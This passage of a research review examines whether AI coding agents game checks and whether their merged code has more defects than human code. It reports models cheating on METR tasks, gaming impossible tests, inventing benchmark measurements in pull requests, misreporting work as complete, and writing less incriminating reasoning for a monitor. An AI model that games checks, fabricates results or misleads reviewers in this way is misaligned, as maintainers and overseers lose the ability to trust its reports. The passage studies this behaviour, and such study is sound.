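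METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had run with its standard agent setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
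|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Every row uses the same runs. The estimate is so sensitive because a few long tasks largely determine it, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of them. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. According to Transformer, the lowest is roughly level with the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Even the lowest figure may be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success.

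METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

OpenAI had seen similar behavior itself. In its system card for GPT-5.6, the published report on the model's safety testing, the company acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results," as quoted by R&D World.

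### Do newer models game tests less?

Developers' own tests in 2026 mostly show improvement from one model to the next. The Anthropic figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The figures on misleading claims come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

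| What the test counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming of impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against gaming | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Misleading claims about the model's own capabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% |
| Attacks on an off-limits system during very hard security tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
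| Lower-severity misbehavior in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.46% | GPT-6 Astra: 13.62% |

OpenAI also tested for false reports in coding tasks, such as a model claiming to have run a check it never ran. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements at four times Astra's rate. OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the ratio is more informative than either model's rate alone.

The last row of the table comes closest to ordinary work. OpenAI used both models to replay the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor classified the results. Most of what the monitor flagged was minor, such as overstated confidence or an exaggerated claim of success. The number of tasks with more serious flags fell from 73 to 34.

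Part of this decline may come from weaker detection. The monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. Astra also mentioned the possibility of a test more often in its reasoning, in 9.6% of the replayed tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

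The improvement hasn't been steady. In ImpossibleBench, the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but more capable models generally cheated more. OpenAI's models also improved less from one version to the next. Nearly a year after GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for detected cheating. OpenAI says it penalized cheating when training Astra, which followed about ten weeks later. That may account for some of the difference between Astra and Sol. Claude Mythos Preview gamed one in five impossible problems even when prompted not to.

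### Wrong results without an error

The most harmful outcome for the shop is a program that runs normally and charges 50 instead of 95. It seems nobody has systematically tested whether newer models produce more code of this kind, which is a separate question from whether they game tests. A good test would give old and new models the same tasks, with missing or faulty data, and compare the programs' output with known answers.

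*Why do models task game* gives a detailed example from a single model. The researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. A local script measured speed and appearance, but the corresponding CI test was switched off. If the agent missed the target, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the PR as a draft.

In 2 of 77 runs, the agent noted in its reasoning that CI would not check the charts' appearance, then marked a PR with altered charts as ready. In one of these, the program ran without errors in 143 milliseconds, but only 7.7% of its output matched the original. In the commit message, the agent reported the speedup but not the change in appearance.

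The researchers then restarted this run many times from just before the agent's decision. When they added a notice that the CI test was back on, the agent stopped submitting the altered charts. A notice that the test was still off made little difference, so the effect came from the check rather than the reminder. This is good evidence that a gap in the checks can cause a silent failure, although the failure was rare.

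False reports were more common when the measurements were unreliable. In another run of the same task, the computer was overloaded and the speed test gave erratic results, none of them under 150 milliseconds. The agent invented a passing result for its pull request description, and did so again in 38 of 100 repeats of that step. A maintainer who trusted the description would have merged code that had never met the speed target. When an automated reviewer asked whether anyone had verified the speed, the agent replied with invented measurements in 109 of 691 repeats.

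### When the agent doesn't know the right behavior

Some silencing may have nothing to do with rewards. Mypy can report that the lamp's price may be missing, but not what the shop's code should do in that case. The answer may be in a file the agent hasn't opened, or only the owner may know it. An agent that counts the missing price as zero may have assumed the lamp was a free gift.

For *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read 306 rejected bug-fix PRs to find out why they were rejected. The PRs were by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and all came from the AIDev dataset and dated from July 2025 or earlier. In 21, the builds or tests had failed, which led the researchers to conclude that agents often lack information about how to write, configure and run a project's tests. Another 17 contained an incorrect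 or incomplete fix, and in 2 the agent had misunderstood the requirements. The researchers found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections, almost half.

Ehsani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sample of 562 rejected agent PRs of all kinds. Builds or tests failed in 99, the implementation was incorrect in 19, and the agent had not followed a reviewer's instructions in 9.

These counts show that agents misunderstand some tasks, but they are weak evidence about silencing. When a maintainer rejected a PR for a failing check, the failure was still visible. If an agent had silenced the error because it lacked context, the check would have passed and the PR might well have been merged.

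The better evidence comes from CodeCureAgent, which wrongly silenced some real warnings even after searching the project for context. Its task was to tell real warnings from false ones, so trying to pass the checks doesn't obviously explain those mistakes. But missing context explains little in ImpossibleBench, because the agents had the specification and clear instructions to follow it over the tests.

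### Habits from human code

Language models learn to program largely from human-written code, and Hu and colleagues found many suppressions in such code. This probably explains why agents silence problems in the ways they do, since an agent could hardly write `# type: ignore` without having encountered it.

Copying human code doesn't easily explain when agents silence problems. An agent that only imitated people would behave much the same whoever reviewed its work, but DeepSeek v4 Pro changed its approach depending on the reviewer. Imitation alone also wouldn't explain why agents in AIDev added `any` more often than humans did, although larger PRs might explain it. A proper test would be to train similar models on code with and without suppressions, then give them the same warnings. No such experiment seems to be public.

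### Intent, and the step to ordinary pull requests

An agent can game a check without intending to deceive. Zhong and colleagues mention a program from 1998 that used trial and error to find ways to land a simulated aircraft, keeping whatever scored best. It found a landing with a force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator recorded the force as zero and gave the landing a perfect score. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an agent's habit of silencing errors in the same way, if doing so scores well.

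The written reasoning of today's models gives mixed evidence on whether their false reports are deception. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, was explicitly told not to suppress the errors in the type-error task. After runs in which it had taken a shortcut anyway, the researchers asked whether the work was complete and correct. In 92% of cases its reasoning stated that the work was not, but its answer to the user did so in only 33%. That looks like deception, but *Why do models task game* also describes many false reports where the reasoning showed no sign of a plan and was often little more than a remark that it was time to summarize the work.

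In the run with erratic speed measurements, DeepSeek v4 Pro marked its PR as ready in 73 of 96 repeats. After a notice that CI would now test the speed, it marked the PR as ready in 55 of 57 repeats, often reasoning that it could try again if the test failed. An agent trying to avoid detection would have done this less often after the notice. OpenAI attributes most misbehavior in coding to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively.

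The experiments show that agents from 2025 and 2026 game checks when a task is impossible or very hard, and that prompts and expected checks affect how often they do it. It is reasonable to infer that the same tendency produces suppressions in ordinary PRs, because the agent works in the same loop and the easy edit gets the same result. But most maintainers set tasks that are possible, while the researchers usually chose theirs to provoke gaming. Not all the field data support this inference either, since Milanese and colleagues found that agents deleted tests less often than people did. Logs of agents' sessions could show whether a warning appeared just before the agent added a suppression, but a public PR usually contains only the finished change.

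## The view that agent-written code has more defects

If agents silence problems in ordinary work as they do in experiments, their merged code should need more repairs than people's. There is fair evidence that it needed more in the first half of 2025. Automated tools have also reported many more issues in AI-written code than in human code, but those counts are harder to interpret.

The oldest counts come from laboratory studies of GitHub Copilot, which in 2021 was an autocomplete tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) tested Copilot on 89 programming scenarios relevant to security. Around 40% of Copilot's output contained vulnerabilities, according to a summary in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025). That rate applies to risky scenarios rather than ordinary code, and there is no human rate to compare it with.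 A review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), reports that later versions improved but still produced insecure code. Unlike an autocomplete tool, an agent can run its code, read the errors and revise its work before anyone sees it, so pull requests are now a better place to look for defects than single suggestions.

### CodeRabbit's count of issues

In *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 open-source PRs from December 2025 or earlier. The 320 PRs it labelled as AI co-authored averaged 10.83 issues each, 1.68 times the average of 6.45 for the 150 it treated as human.

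Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* also gives the counts for the two highest severity grades. The third row below shows the totals minus those two counts.

| Severity | Issues per human PR | Issues per AI PR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2.40 | 3.41 | 1.42 |
| Major | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Minor or trivial | 1.48 | 2.95 | 1.99 |
| All | 6.45 | 10.83 | 1.68 |

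CodeRabbit's claim that severity escalates with AI holds only for the number of serious issues per PR, which did rise. The share of issues graded critical or major was slightly lower in AI PRs, at 73% compared with 77% in human PRs. The grades also look inflated, because few open-source projects could function if the average human PR really contained 2.4 critical faults.

The gap varies a lot by category:

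| Kind of issue | AI PRs compared with human PRs |
|---|---|
| Excessive input and output, such as reading a file repeatedly | About 8 times as many |
| Readability | More than 3 times |
| Formatting | 2.66 times |
| Errors in algorithms and business logic | More than 2 times |
| Gaps in error handling | Nearly 2 times |
| Naming | Nearly 2 times |
| Logic and correctness overall | 1.75 times |
| Security overall | About 1.5 times |
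| Spelling, and code that is hard to test | Fewer than in human PRs |

The rows on logic and error handling are the most relevant to almost-right code. CodeRabbit found that AI code often leaves out checks for missing values, the same mistake that made the shop's lamp free. The report's security figure of 2.74 is the top of a range ("up to 2.74×"), not the overall increase.

CodeRabbit could not confirm who had written each PR, so it looked for signs of AI co-authorship and assumed that PRs without any were human. If AI code does have more issues, unlabelled AI code in the human group would make the measured gap too small, so this weakness doesn't count against the finding. "AI co-authored" is also broader than "written by an agent", since a developer who accepted some suggestions from a chatbot might credit it too.

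PR size is a more serious problem. CodeRabbit counted issues per 100 PRs, not per thousand changed lines. If the AI PRs were on average 1.68 times as long, the issue density could be the same in both groups. Length can't explain the whole pattern, because it would raise every category by roughly the same factor, and the AI PRs had three times as many readability issues but fewer spelling mistakes. But the overall ratios for logic and security are close to 1.68, so length could explain most of the gap in the two categories that matter most.

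CodeRabbit may also have overstated its statistical certainty. According to its press release, the company tested the differences with Poisson rate ratios. A simple Poisson model assumes that issues occur independently, so the counts per PR should be fairly even. The AI PRs averaged 10.83 issues, and under this model about nine in ten would have 15 or fewer. In fact, nine in ten had 26 or fewer, so the issues clustered in certain PRs. Unless the company corrected for this, its margins of error are too narrow. The overall gap is probably large enough to remain statistically significant after the correction. The eightfold increase in excessive input and output is much less certain, because performance issues of any kind were rare.

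### Are CodeRabbit's findings real?

The issues in the report are findings from automated review, not confirmed defects, and CodeRabbit sorted them using its own classification. The company also has an interest in the result, and it ends its announcement by inviting readers to try its product.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit's review comments in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Of 31,073 comments, developers rejected 56.3% and accepted 36.4%. The remaining 7.3% led to a discussion among colleagues.

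Developers rejected 56.3% of CodeRabbit's comments, but many of those comments were valid. In these cases, the developers had chosen a simpler solution on purpose or preferred their own style. They rejected 7,570 comments, or 24% of the total, because the problem didn't exist. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that some code would keep loading pages of questions forever. The developer replied that the loading would stop because the server decides whether there is a next page.

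Lin and colleagues also included only comments that had received a reply, which was 9% of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit had left on code in these projects. A developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, so replies may overrepresent disagreement. GPT-5.1 classified most of the replies, and it was instructed to label a reply as a rejection unless the reply accepted the suggestion or asked a colleague about it. Its labels agreed substantially with the researchers' own on a sample of 297.

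The counts of logic errors in CodeRabbit's report may be less reliable than its counts of untidy code. Developers dismissed as invalid 35.1% of comments about how the code works, compared with 25.1% of comments about maintainability. Invalid meant false, redundant or outside the scope of the PR.

But even a tool that is often wrong can compare two groups fairly. If half the findings in each group were false, the AI PRs would average 5.4 real issues and the human PRs 3.2, and the ratio would still be 1.68. If the tool instead raised three false alarms on every PR, the real averages would be 7.83 and 3.45, and the ratio would rise to 2.27.

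False alarms can explain the gap only if they make up a larger share of the findings in AI PRs. For example, if 60% of the findings in human PRs were real, only 36% of those in AI PRs could be. That difference is large but possible. Lin and colleagues traced 43% of the false alarms to the tool's limited understanding of the wider system's design, so it may be wrong more often on some kinds of work. If the AI PRs contained more of that work, they would get more false alarms. A reviewing model might also flag code more readily when the PR's description credits an AI.

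Lin and colleagues compared types of comment, not comments on AI code with comments on human code, so their results don't show whether this happened. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of findings from each group without knowing who wrote the code.

### Fixes after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did that kind of check in their study of follow-up fixes, which are a closer measure of real defects because the project later had to repair the merged code.

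Two researchers labelled the first 50 pairs of merges and possible fixes. They saw each pair's titles, descriptions, commit messages and changes to the shared files, and labelled it "direct fix", "related touch" or "unrelated". Only direct fixes counted. For example, if an agent had added a page counter, a later PR that corrected the counter's formula would be a direct fix, but one that repaired another function in the same file would not.

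The researchers used the 45 pairs they agreed on to develop instructions for the model judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge then labelled the remaining pairs, of which 2,510 began with an agent's merge and 2,206 with a human's. One researcher relabelled 50 of these pairs from each group. In each group, the judge had labelled 30 of the 50 pairs "direct fix", and the researcher confirmed 27 of those labels. The judge's precision, the share of its "direct fix" labels that were right, was therefore 90% for both agents and humans.

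The equal precision in the two groups matters more than the 90% itself, because errors that affect both groups equally leave the ratio unchanged. The check covered only 30 labels per group, so the true precision could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. But even with 74% for agents and 97% for humans, the corrected rates would be 2.7% and 2.3%, so false "direct fix" labels alone are unlikely to explain the gap. However, precision doesn't measure how many real fixes the judge missed. Agents opened most of the fixes to agents' merges, and if they describe faults more explicitly than people do, the judge may have found a larger share of those fixes.

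The verified fixes give these odds:

| | Verified fix within 30 days | No verified fix | Share with a fix | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent merges | 74 | 1,938 | 3.68% | 74 / 1,938 = 0.03818 |
| Human merges | 95 | 3,968 | 2.34% | 95 / 3,968 = 0.02394 |

Dividing 0.03818 by 0.02394 gives the raw odds ratio of 1.59. This figure pools all the projects, so it would be misleading if agents did more of their work in projects that repair code often. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also calculated the ratio within repositories, using the Mantel-Haenszel method to give more weight to repositories with more data, and got almost the same result, 1.62. Differences between projects therefore explain little of the gap. The confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39 is consistent with odds anywhere from slightly higher to more than double.

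The gap also existed when the researchers counted every candidate fix, before the judge had labelled any. The odds ratio within repositories was 1.41, with an interval from 1.19 to 1.68. Fixes to agents' merges were more common from the first day, and half of the fixes in each group came within a week.

This is stronger evidence than CodeRabbit's because each verified fix is a repair that a project chose to merge. But it covers a narrow period. Each merge had to be observed for 30 days before the shared cut-off on June 28, 2025, so the latest merges date from the end of May, about two weeks after Codex was released. Only four merges were Cursor's, and none of Copilot's had a verified fix, so nearly all of the 74 fixes must have followed merges by Codex or Devin.

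The comparison also doesn't adjust for each PR's task. If the agents in a project built new features while people corrected the documentation, the agents' merges would need more fixes even if both worked equally carefully. Harder tasks do seem to lead to more fixes. Among agent merges in the same repository, a PR with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, after adjusting for the number of files, and a change that takes many commits is probably a hard one. Agents may have received harder tasks than people, which would exaggerate the gap, or easier ones, which would hide part of it.

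Agent-written code is also removed sooner. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, the median time to removal was 3 days for symbols (named pieces of code, such as functions) added by agents and 34 days for those added by people. Code may be removed because plans change, not just because it is faulty, so this is only weak evidence that agents' code has more defects.

### The same function from a person and a model

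Giving people and models the same task is one way to rule out differences in the work. Cotroneo and colleagues did this with Python and Java functions from open-source projects. They had three models write each function from its docstring, the short description a programmer writes at the top of a function, and then checked every version with static-analysis tools. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added C, which brought the total to 787,562 functions.

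The table gives the share of functions with at least one quality issue. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 (from 2023) for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C.

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.5% | 34.3% | 45.9% |
| OpenAI model | 38.7% | 35.3% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 69.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 27.2% | 46.0% |

Only DeepSeek-Coder did worse than people in all three languages. In Python and Java, the human functions had more issues in total than those of two of the three models. These totals don't support the statement by Improta and colleagues, in a summary of their own results, that AI code has substantially more defects in those two languages.

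One Pylint rule produced 202,259 of the 429,247 issues in human Python code, but only 7,108 of ChatGPT's 185,110. It warns when code uses a part of another object whose name starts with an underscore, which by convention marks it as internal. Developers of large projects often do this on purpose, so the warning is often a false alarm. Uneven false alarms like these could also distort CodeRabbit's comparison, but here they make human code look worse. Without that rule, human code has about 227,000 issues, ChatGPT's has 178,000, DeepSeek-Coder's more than 300,000 and Qwen's 469,000, so two of the three models do worse than people.

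Much of Qwen's total comes from a different rule, which flags function arguments that the code never uses. It flagged 213,264 in Qwen's functions and about 27,000 in the human ones. Improta and colleagues suggest that the models copy arguments from the description without using them in the code. Some unused arguments are harmless, but others are a sign of almost-right code. If the page counter accepted `per_page` but always divided by ten, it would work for the shop's current layout but give wrong answers once somebody changed the number of items per page.

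AI code looks worse when issues are counted per line. The models' functions were roughly half as long as the human ones, so a model with the same number of issues per function had about twice as many per line. Among the Python and Java results, only ChatGPT's Python had about as many issues per line as human code. Whether this is the fairer measure depends on why the functions were shorter. If a model did the same job in half the lines, the issues per function matter more. If it left out error handling and unusual cases, the short function has a defect that static analysis may not detect. The researchers compared the functions by static analysis and didn't test whether they worked as described.

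Security produced a more consistent result. Cotroneo and colleagues searched for vulnerabilities with Semgrep, a tool that looks for risky patterns in code. These are the shares of functions in which it found at least one:

| Author | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% |

All three models did worse than people in both languages, although Qwen's difference in Python was tiny. The models' more serious weaknesses included hardcoded secrets, such as passwords written into the program, and command injection, which lets an attacker make the program run commands of their choice. In C, however, Improta and colleagues found more high-severity memory-safety problems in human code than in the models' code.

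The design put the models at a disadvantage in one respect. The human functions came from published projects, where other people may have reviewed and corrected them over the years. The models wrote their functions in one attempt, without access to the rest of the project or a chance to run the code. Without information about where a project keeps its passwords, a model may well write in a placeholder, which Semgrep can report as a hardcoded secret. Some of the models' output was also empty or not valid code, including 15.5% of DeepSeek-Coder's Java functions. An agent would usually detect such a failure the first time it ran the program.

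The models are also old. Improta and colleagues tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks as well. Its code had quality issues in about two thirds of them and security findings in about one third. But the tasks came from a benchmark the researchers had built from functions especially prone to such issues, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work and can't be compared with the human rates above. The results do show that a 2026 model still makes the same kinds of mistakes.

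Developers can reject or correct a model's first attempt before they commit it, which may remove much of the difference between AI and human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) applies more than 50 measures to code in real projects that was probably AI-generated. The differences from human code were much smaller than in earlier studies, and the researchers attribute this to developers using AI carefully.

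## The view that agent-written code is no worse

People who think agent-written code is no worse than human code claim only that it causes no more trouble once merged. They can accept that agents make many mistakes, if developers correct or reject the worst of the code before merging. Four large field studies from 2026 support this claim, and one includes code written as late as April 2026, much newer than anything in AIDev.

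### Reverts and later changes in AIDev

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared the 33,596 agent PRs in AIDev's curated subset with 4,027 human PRs from the same period, December 2024 to July 2025. The human PRs came from 810 repositories that also had agent PRs, with a cap on how many any one repository could supply. Kraishan then checked the 90 days after each merge for signs of a revert:

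| Author | Merged PRs | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio against humans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 | 0.60 to 1.36 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 | 0.79 to 1.25 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 | 0.93 to 1.31 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 | 1.11 to 1.54 |
| Humans | About 3,000 | 11.5% | 1 | |

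Codex did clearly better than people and Devin clearly worse, while the other three agents were not clearly different from people. The five agents together had a revert rate of about 7.7%. Without Codex, the rate was about 13.0%, slightly above the human rate, so the agents' good combined result depends on Codex.

The main weakness is how Kraishan identified reverts. For each merged PR, the program took the file that the PR had changed most and searched the later commits to that file for messages describing a revert. It didn't check what those commits undid. Suppose an agent's PR adds the page counter to a file called `listing.py`. A month later, a developer changes the color of the buttons in the same file, dislikes the result and reverts it. Kraishan's method would count the page counter as reverted, although nobody touched it.

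Many of these reverts probably undid something else. In a separate census of repositories, described below, developers reverted between 0.9% and 1.6% of human commits. A PR can contain several commits, so the revert rate for PRs should be somewhat higher, but that probably doesn't explain a rate as high as 11.5%.

Differences in file activity don't explain Codex's low rate. False reverts should be more common in busy files, and the files Codex had changed received slightly more later commits than the files people had changed.

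Differences between projects might explain the difference in revert rates. The table covers 23,248 merged agent PRs, but only 9,750 agent PRs came from the 810 repositories that supplied the human ones, so more than half of the merged agent PRs must come from projects with no human PRs in the comparison. Some teams revert a faulty change while others correct it in place, so the two groups could have different revert rates even if their code were equally good. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of follow-up fixes by comparing agents and people within each repository.

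Kraishan also counted all later commits to each PR's most-changed file and found no sign that agents' code needed much more work than human code. Files changed by Copilot needed less work than those changed by people, and the differences for the other agents were negligible. Comparing later commits per changed line exaggerates Claude Code's advantage because its PRs were much larger. Its PRs had a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for human PRs, but its median PR changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the median human PR. At those rates, a PR of median size would have about 2.5 later commits if Claude Code wrote it and 2.8 if a person did.

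*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reaches a similar result by following whole files for up to six months. Developers changed agent-written files less often than human-written ones, and the changes affected a smaller part of each file. The most common reason for changing an agent-written file was to extend a feature, while changes to human-written files were mostly bug fixes and documentation. These results could mean that the agents' code was sound, but the study can't rule out that few people used the code or that developers found it too hard to understand.

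### Fewer security smells

Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript PRs for eight kinds of pattern that pose a security risk, such as a password written into the program or a database query assembled from pieces of text. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agent PRs and 4.6% of human PRs (odds ratio 0.63, confidence interval 0.47 to 0.85).

Much of the gap came from hardcoded credentials, which appeared in 0.9% of agent PRs and 2.2% of human PRs. Hardcoded secrets were a weakness of the models that Cotroneo and colleagues tested, but an agent working in a real repository can look up how the project stores its passwords, and a reviewer can object if it doesn't.

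These are matches for text patterns, not confirmed vulnerabilities. A pattern can match harmless code. An early version of the search for unsafe file paths matched ordinary import statements, which inflated that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. Patterns also can't detect a flaw that depends on how the program works, such as a page that shows one customer's orders to another.

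When Kraishan sorted the PRs into five groups by size, agents had fewer smells per line than people only in the group with the largest PRs. Across all sizes, the differences in smells per line between each agent and the human PRs were negligible. Claude Code had smells in 9.5% of its PRs, about twice the human rate, but that is only about 23 of 241 PRs, and they were drawn from a set of PRs much longer than those from people or the other agents. The results support the claim that agents' code is no worse in this respect, but they are weak evidence that it is better.

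### Bugs traced back to their source

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* makes a fairer comparison because it matches agent and human PRs from the same projects. It covers popular Python repositories up to November 20, 2025. For each repository, the researchers divided the time between the first and last agent PR into four equal periods. They then drew equal numbers of merged agent and human PRs from each period, for a total of 2,275 of each.

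They used SZZ to find the PRs that had introduced bugs. In all four periods, a smaller share of agent PRs than of human PRs had introduced a bug:

| Period of agent use in the repository | p-value | Effect size (Cramér's V) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.560 | 0.015 |
| Second | 0.110 | 0.060 |
| Third | 0.175 | 0.041 |
| Last | 0.021 | 0.068 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were really no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and only the last period meets that standard. Cramér's V measures the strength of the link between who wrote a PR and whether it introduced a bug, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. When the two groups are the same size, V is never smaller than the difference between their shares of PRs that introduced a bug. The gap was therefore at most 6.8 percentage points in the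 last period and 1.5 in the first.

All four results favor the agents, so together they are stronger evidence than the researchers' summary suggests. One significant result in four would be weak evidence by itself, but combining the p-values by Stouffer's method, a standard way to pool independent tests, gives about 0.004. This p-value is somewhat too low because PRs from the same repository are not fully independent, but the agents' lower rate is unlikely to be pure chance.

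It is less certain whether the rate measures real bugs. The researchers used a version of SZZ that, in an earlier evaluation by other researchers, had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67, meaning that 61% of the commits it flagged had not introduced a bug and it missed a third of those that had. Such errors tend to make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose that 20 of 100 agent PRs and 10 of 100 human PRs really introduced a bug. SZZ would find about 13 of those agent PRs and 7 of the human ones. It would also wrongly flag about 31 other PRs. If these were split evenly between the groups, the totals would be about 29 and 22, so the agent rate would look only 30% higher when it was really twice as high.

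Random errors can shrink a gap but don't normally reverse it. SZZ could make agents look better than people when they are worse only if it missed a larger share of the agents' bugs. This could happen because SZZ can't trace a fix that only adds lines, and developers often fix a missing check by adding one. CodeRabbit reported that AI code often lacks checks for missing values, so SZZ may overlook a kind of mistake that agents make more often than people do.

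The agents may also have had less risky tasks. They worked most often on documentation, dependency updates and tests, and correcting a typo in a manual can't break the software. The researchers matched the PRs by project and period but not by task. They found that PRs in the two groups were about the same size in changed lines, so smaller PRs don't explain the result.

The share of agent PRs that introduced bugs fell significantly between the second and third periods. The researchers suggest that agents may have improved or reviewers may have become more experienced. A simpler explanation is that developers had less time to find the bugs in later PRs. That difference in time shouldn't affect the comparison with human PRs, which came from the same periods.

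### Claude Code and other agents that commit directly

AIDev has too few Claude Code PRs to draw many conclusions about that agent. Many developers run Claude Code on their own computers and commit the results without opening a labelled PR. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) instead searched commits in more than 180 million repositories for account names and standard phrases that agents leave in commit messages. It found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to the autumn of 2025.

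They compared these with human commits in the same projects. They did the same for two open-source tools, OpenHands and Aider:

| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Defect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, a difference of about five reverts per thousand commits. Aider's revert rate was about 80% lower than the human rate, but OpenHands's was 34% higher. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands did worse because people often use it in new projects, where many commits are experiments.

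The last column uses a rough version of SZZ. For each commit in which a person fixed a bug, it finds the previous commit to the same file, whether or not that commit touched the faulty line. Suppose Claude Code made 30% of the commits in a project, but only 10% of the commits that came just before a human bug fix. The ratio would be 10 divided by 30, or 0.33. A ratio of 1 means that the agent's commits came just before human fixes as often as chance would predict. All three ratios are well below 1, which seems to show that the agents introduced fewer bugs than people did.

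There are three reasons to doubt this. First, the collection lacked 15% to 46% of the commits made after the period studied, so the last recorded change before a fix was often not the actual last change. Khosravani and Mockus call the ratios the weakest of their quality measures.

The check they ran on the method is also weaker than its agreement rate suggests. They compared it with ordinary, line-by-line SZZ on 357 pairs of fixes and files, and the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person had made the earlier change. But ordinary SZZ attributed only 1.1% of the changes, about four, to an agent, so a method that labeled every change as human would also have agreed with it about 99% of the time.

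The third problem is that the ratio counts only fixes by people. If Claude Code adds a faulty page counter and corrects it the next day, neither commit affects the numerator. This could matter a lot, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents opened most of the fixes to agents' merges. People and agents may also work on different files, in which case the change before a human fix would usually be human, even if both wrote equally faulty code.

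The revert rates don't have these problems and are the study's better evidence. Its results on bug fixes are harder to interpret. Words associated with bug fixes appeared in 55.4% of Claude Code's commit messages and 41.8% of human ones in the same projects. In 18 of 20 projects, the share of commits that fixed bugs rose after developers adopted Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus think developers give the agent more of the repair work, which is plausible. But some of those commits could be repairs to code the agent had just written, and the main argument against that possibility relies on the doubtful defect ratios.

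### A company that doubled its output

The newest evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a business-software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged PRs per engineer, within a year. The firm gave the researchers its records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 PRs. Developers used Cursor at first and later mainly Claude Code.

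Output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, the share of PRs that the firm labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. If AI code failed much more often than human code, a shift this large should have caused a visible rise in failures in the firm's records.

The share of all PRs that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and the share among individual developers' PRs didn't rise when they started using AI. Adjusted to the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high as without AI, while total PRs per developer were 1.8 times as high. This happened even though the share of PRs that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which should have let more faults through.

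The rise in bug fixes is less reassuring. By the same estimate, bug-fix PRs per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than new features (2.1-fold) or PRs overall. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new AI-written code. Reverts don't show which explanation is right, because developers who can get a correction from an agent in minutes have less reason to undo the whole change.

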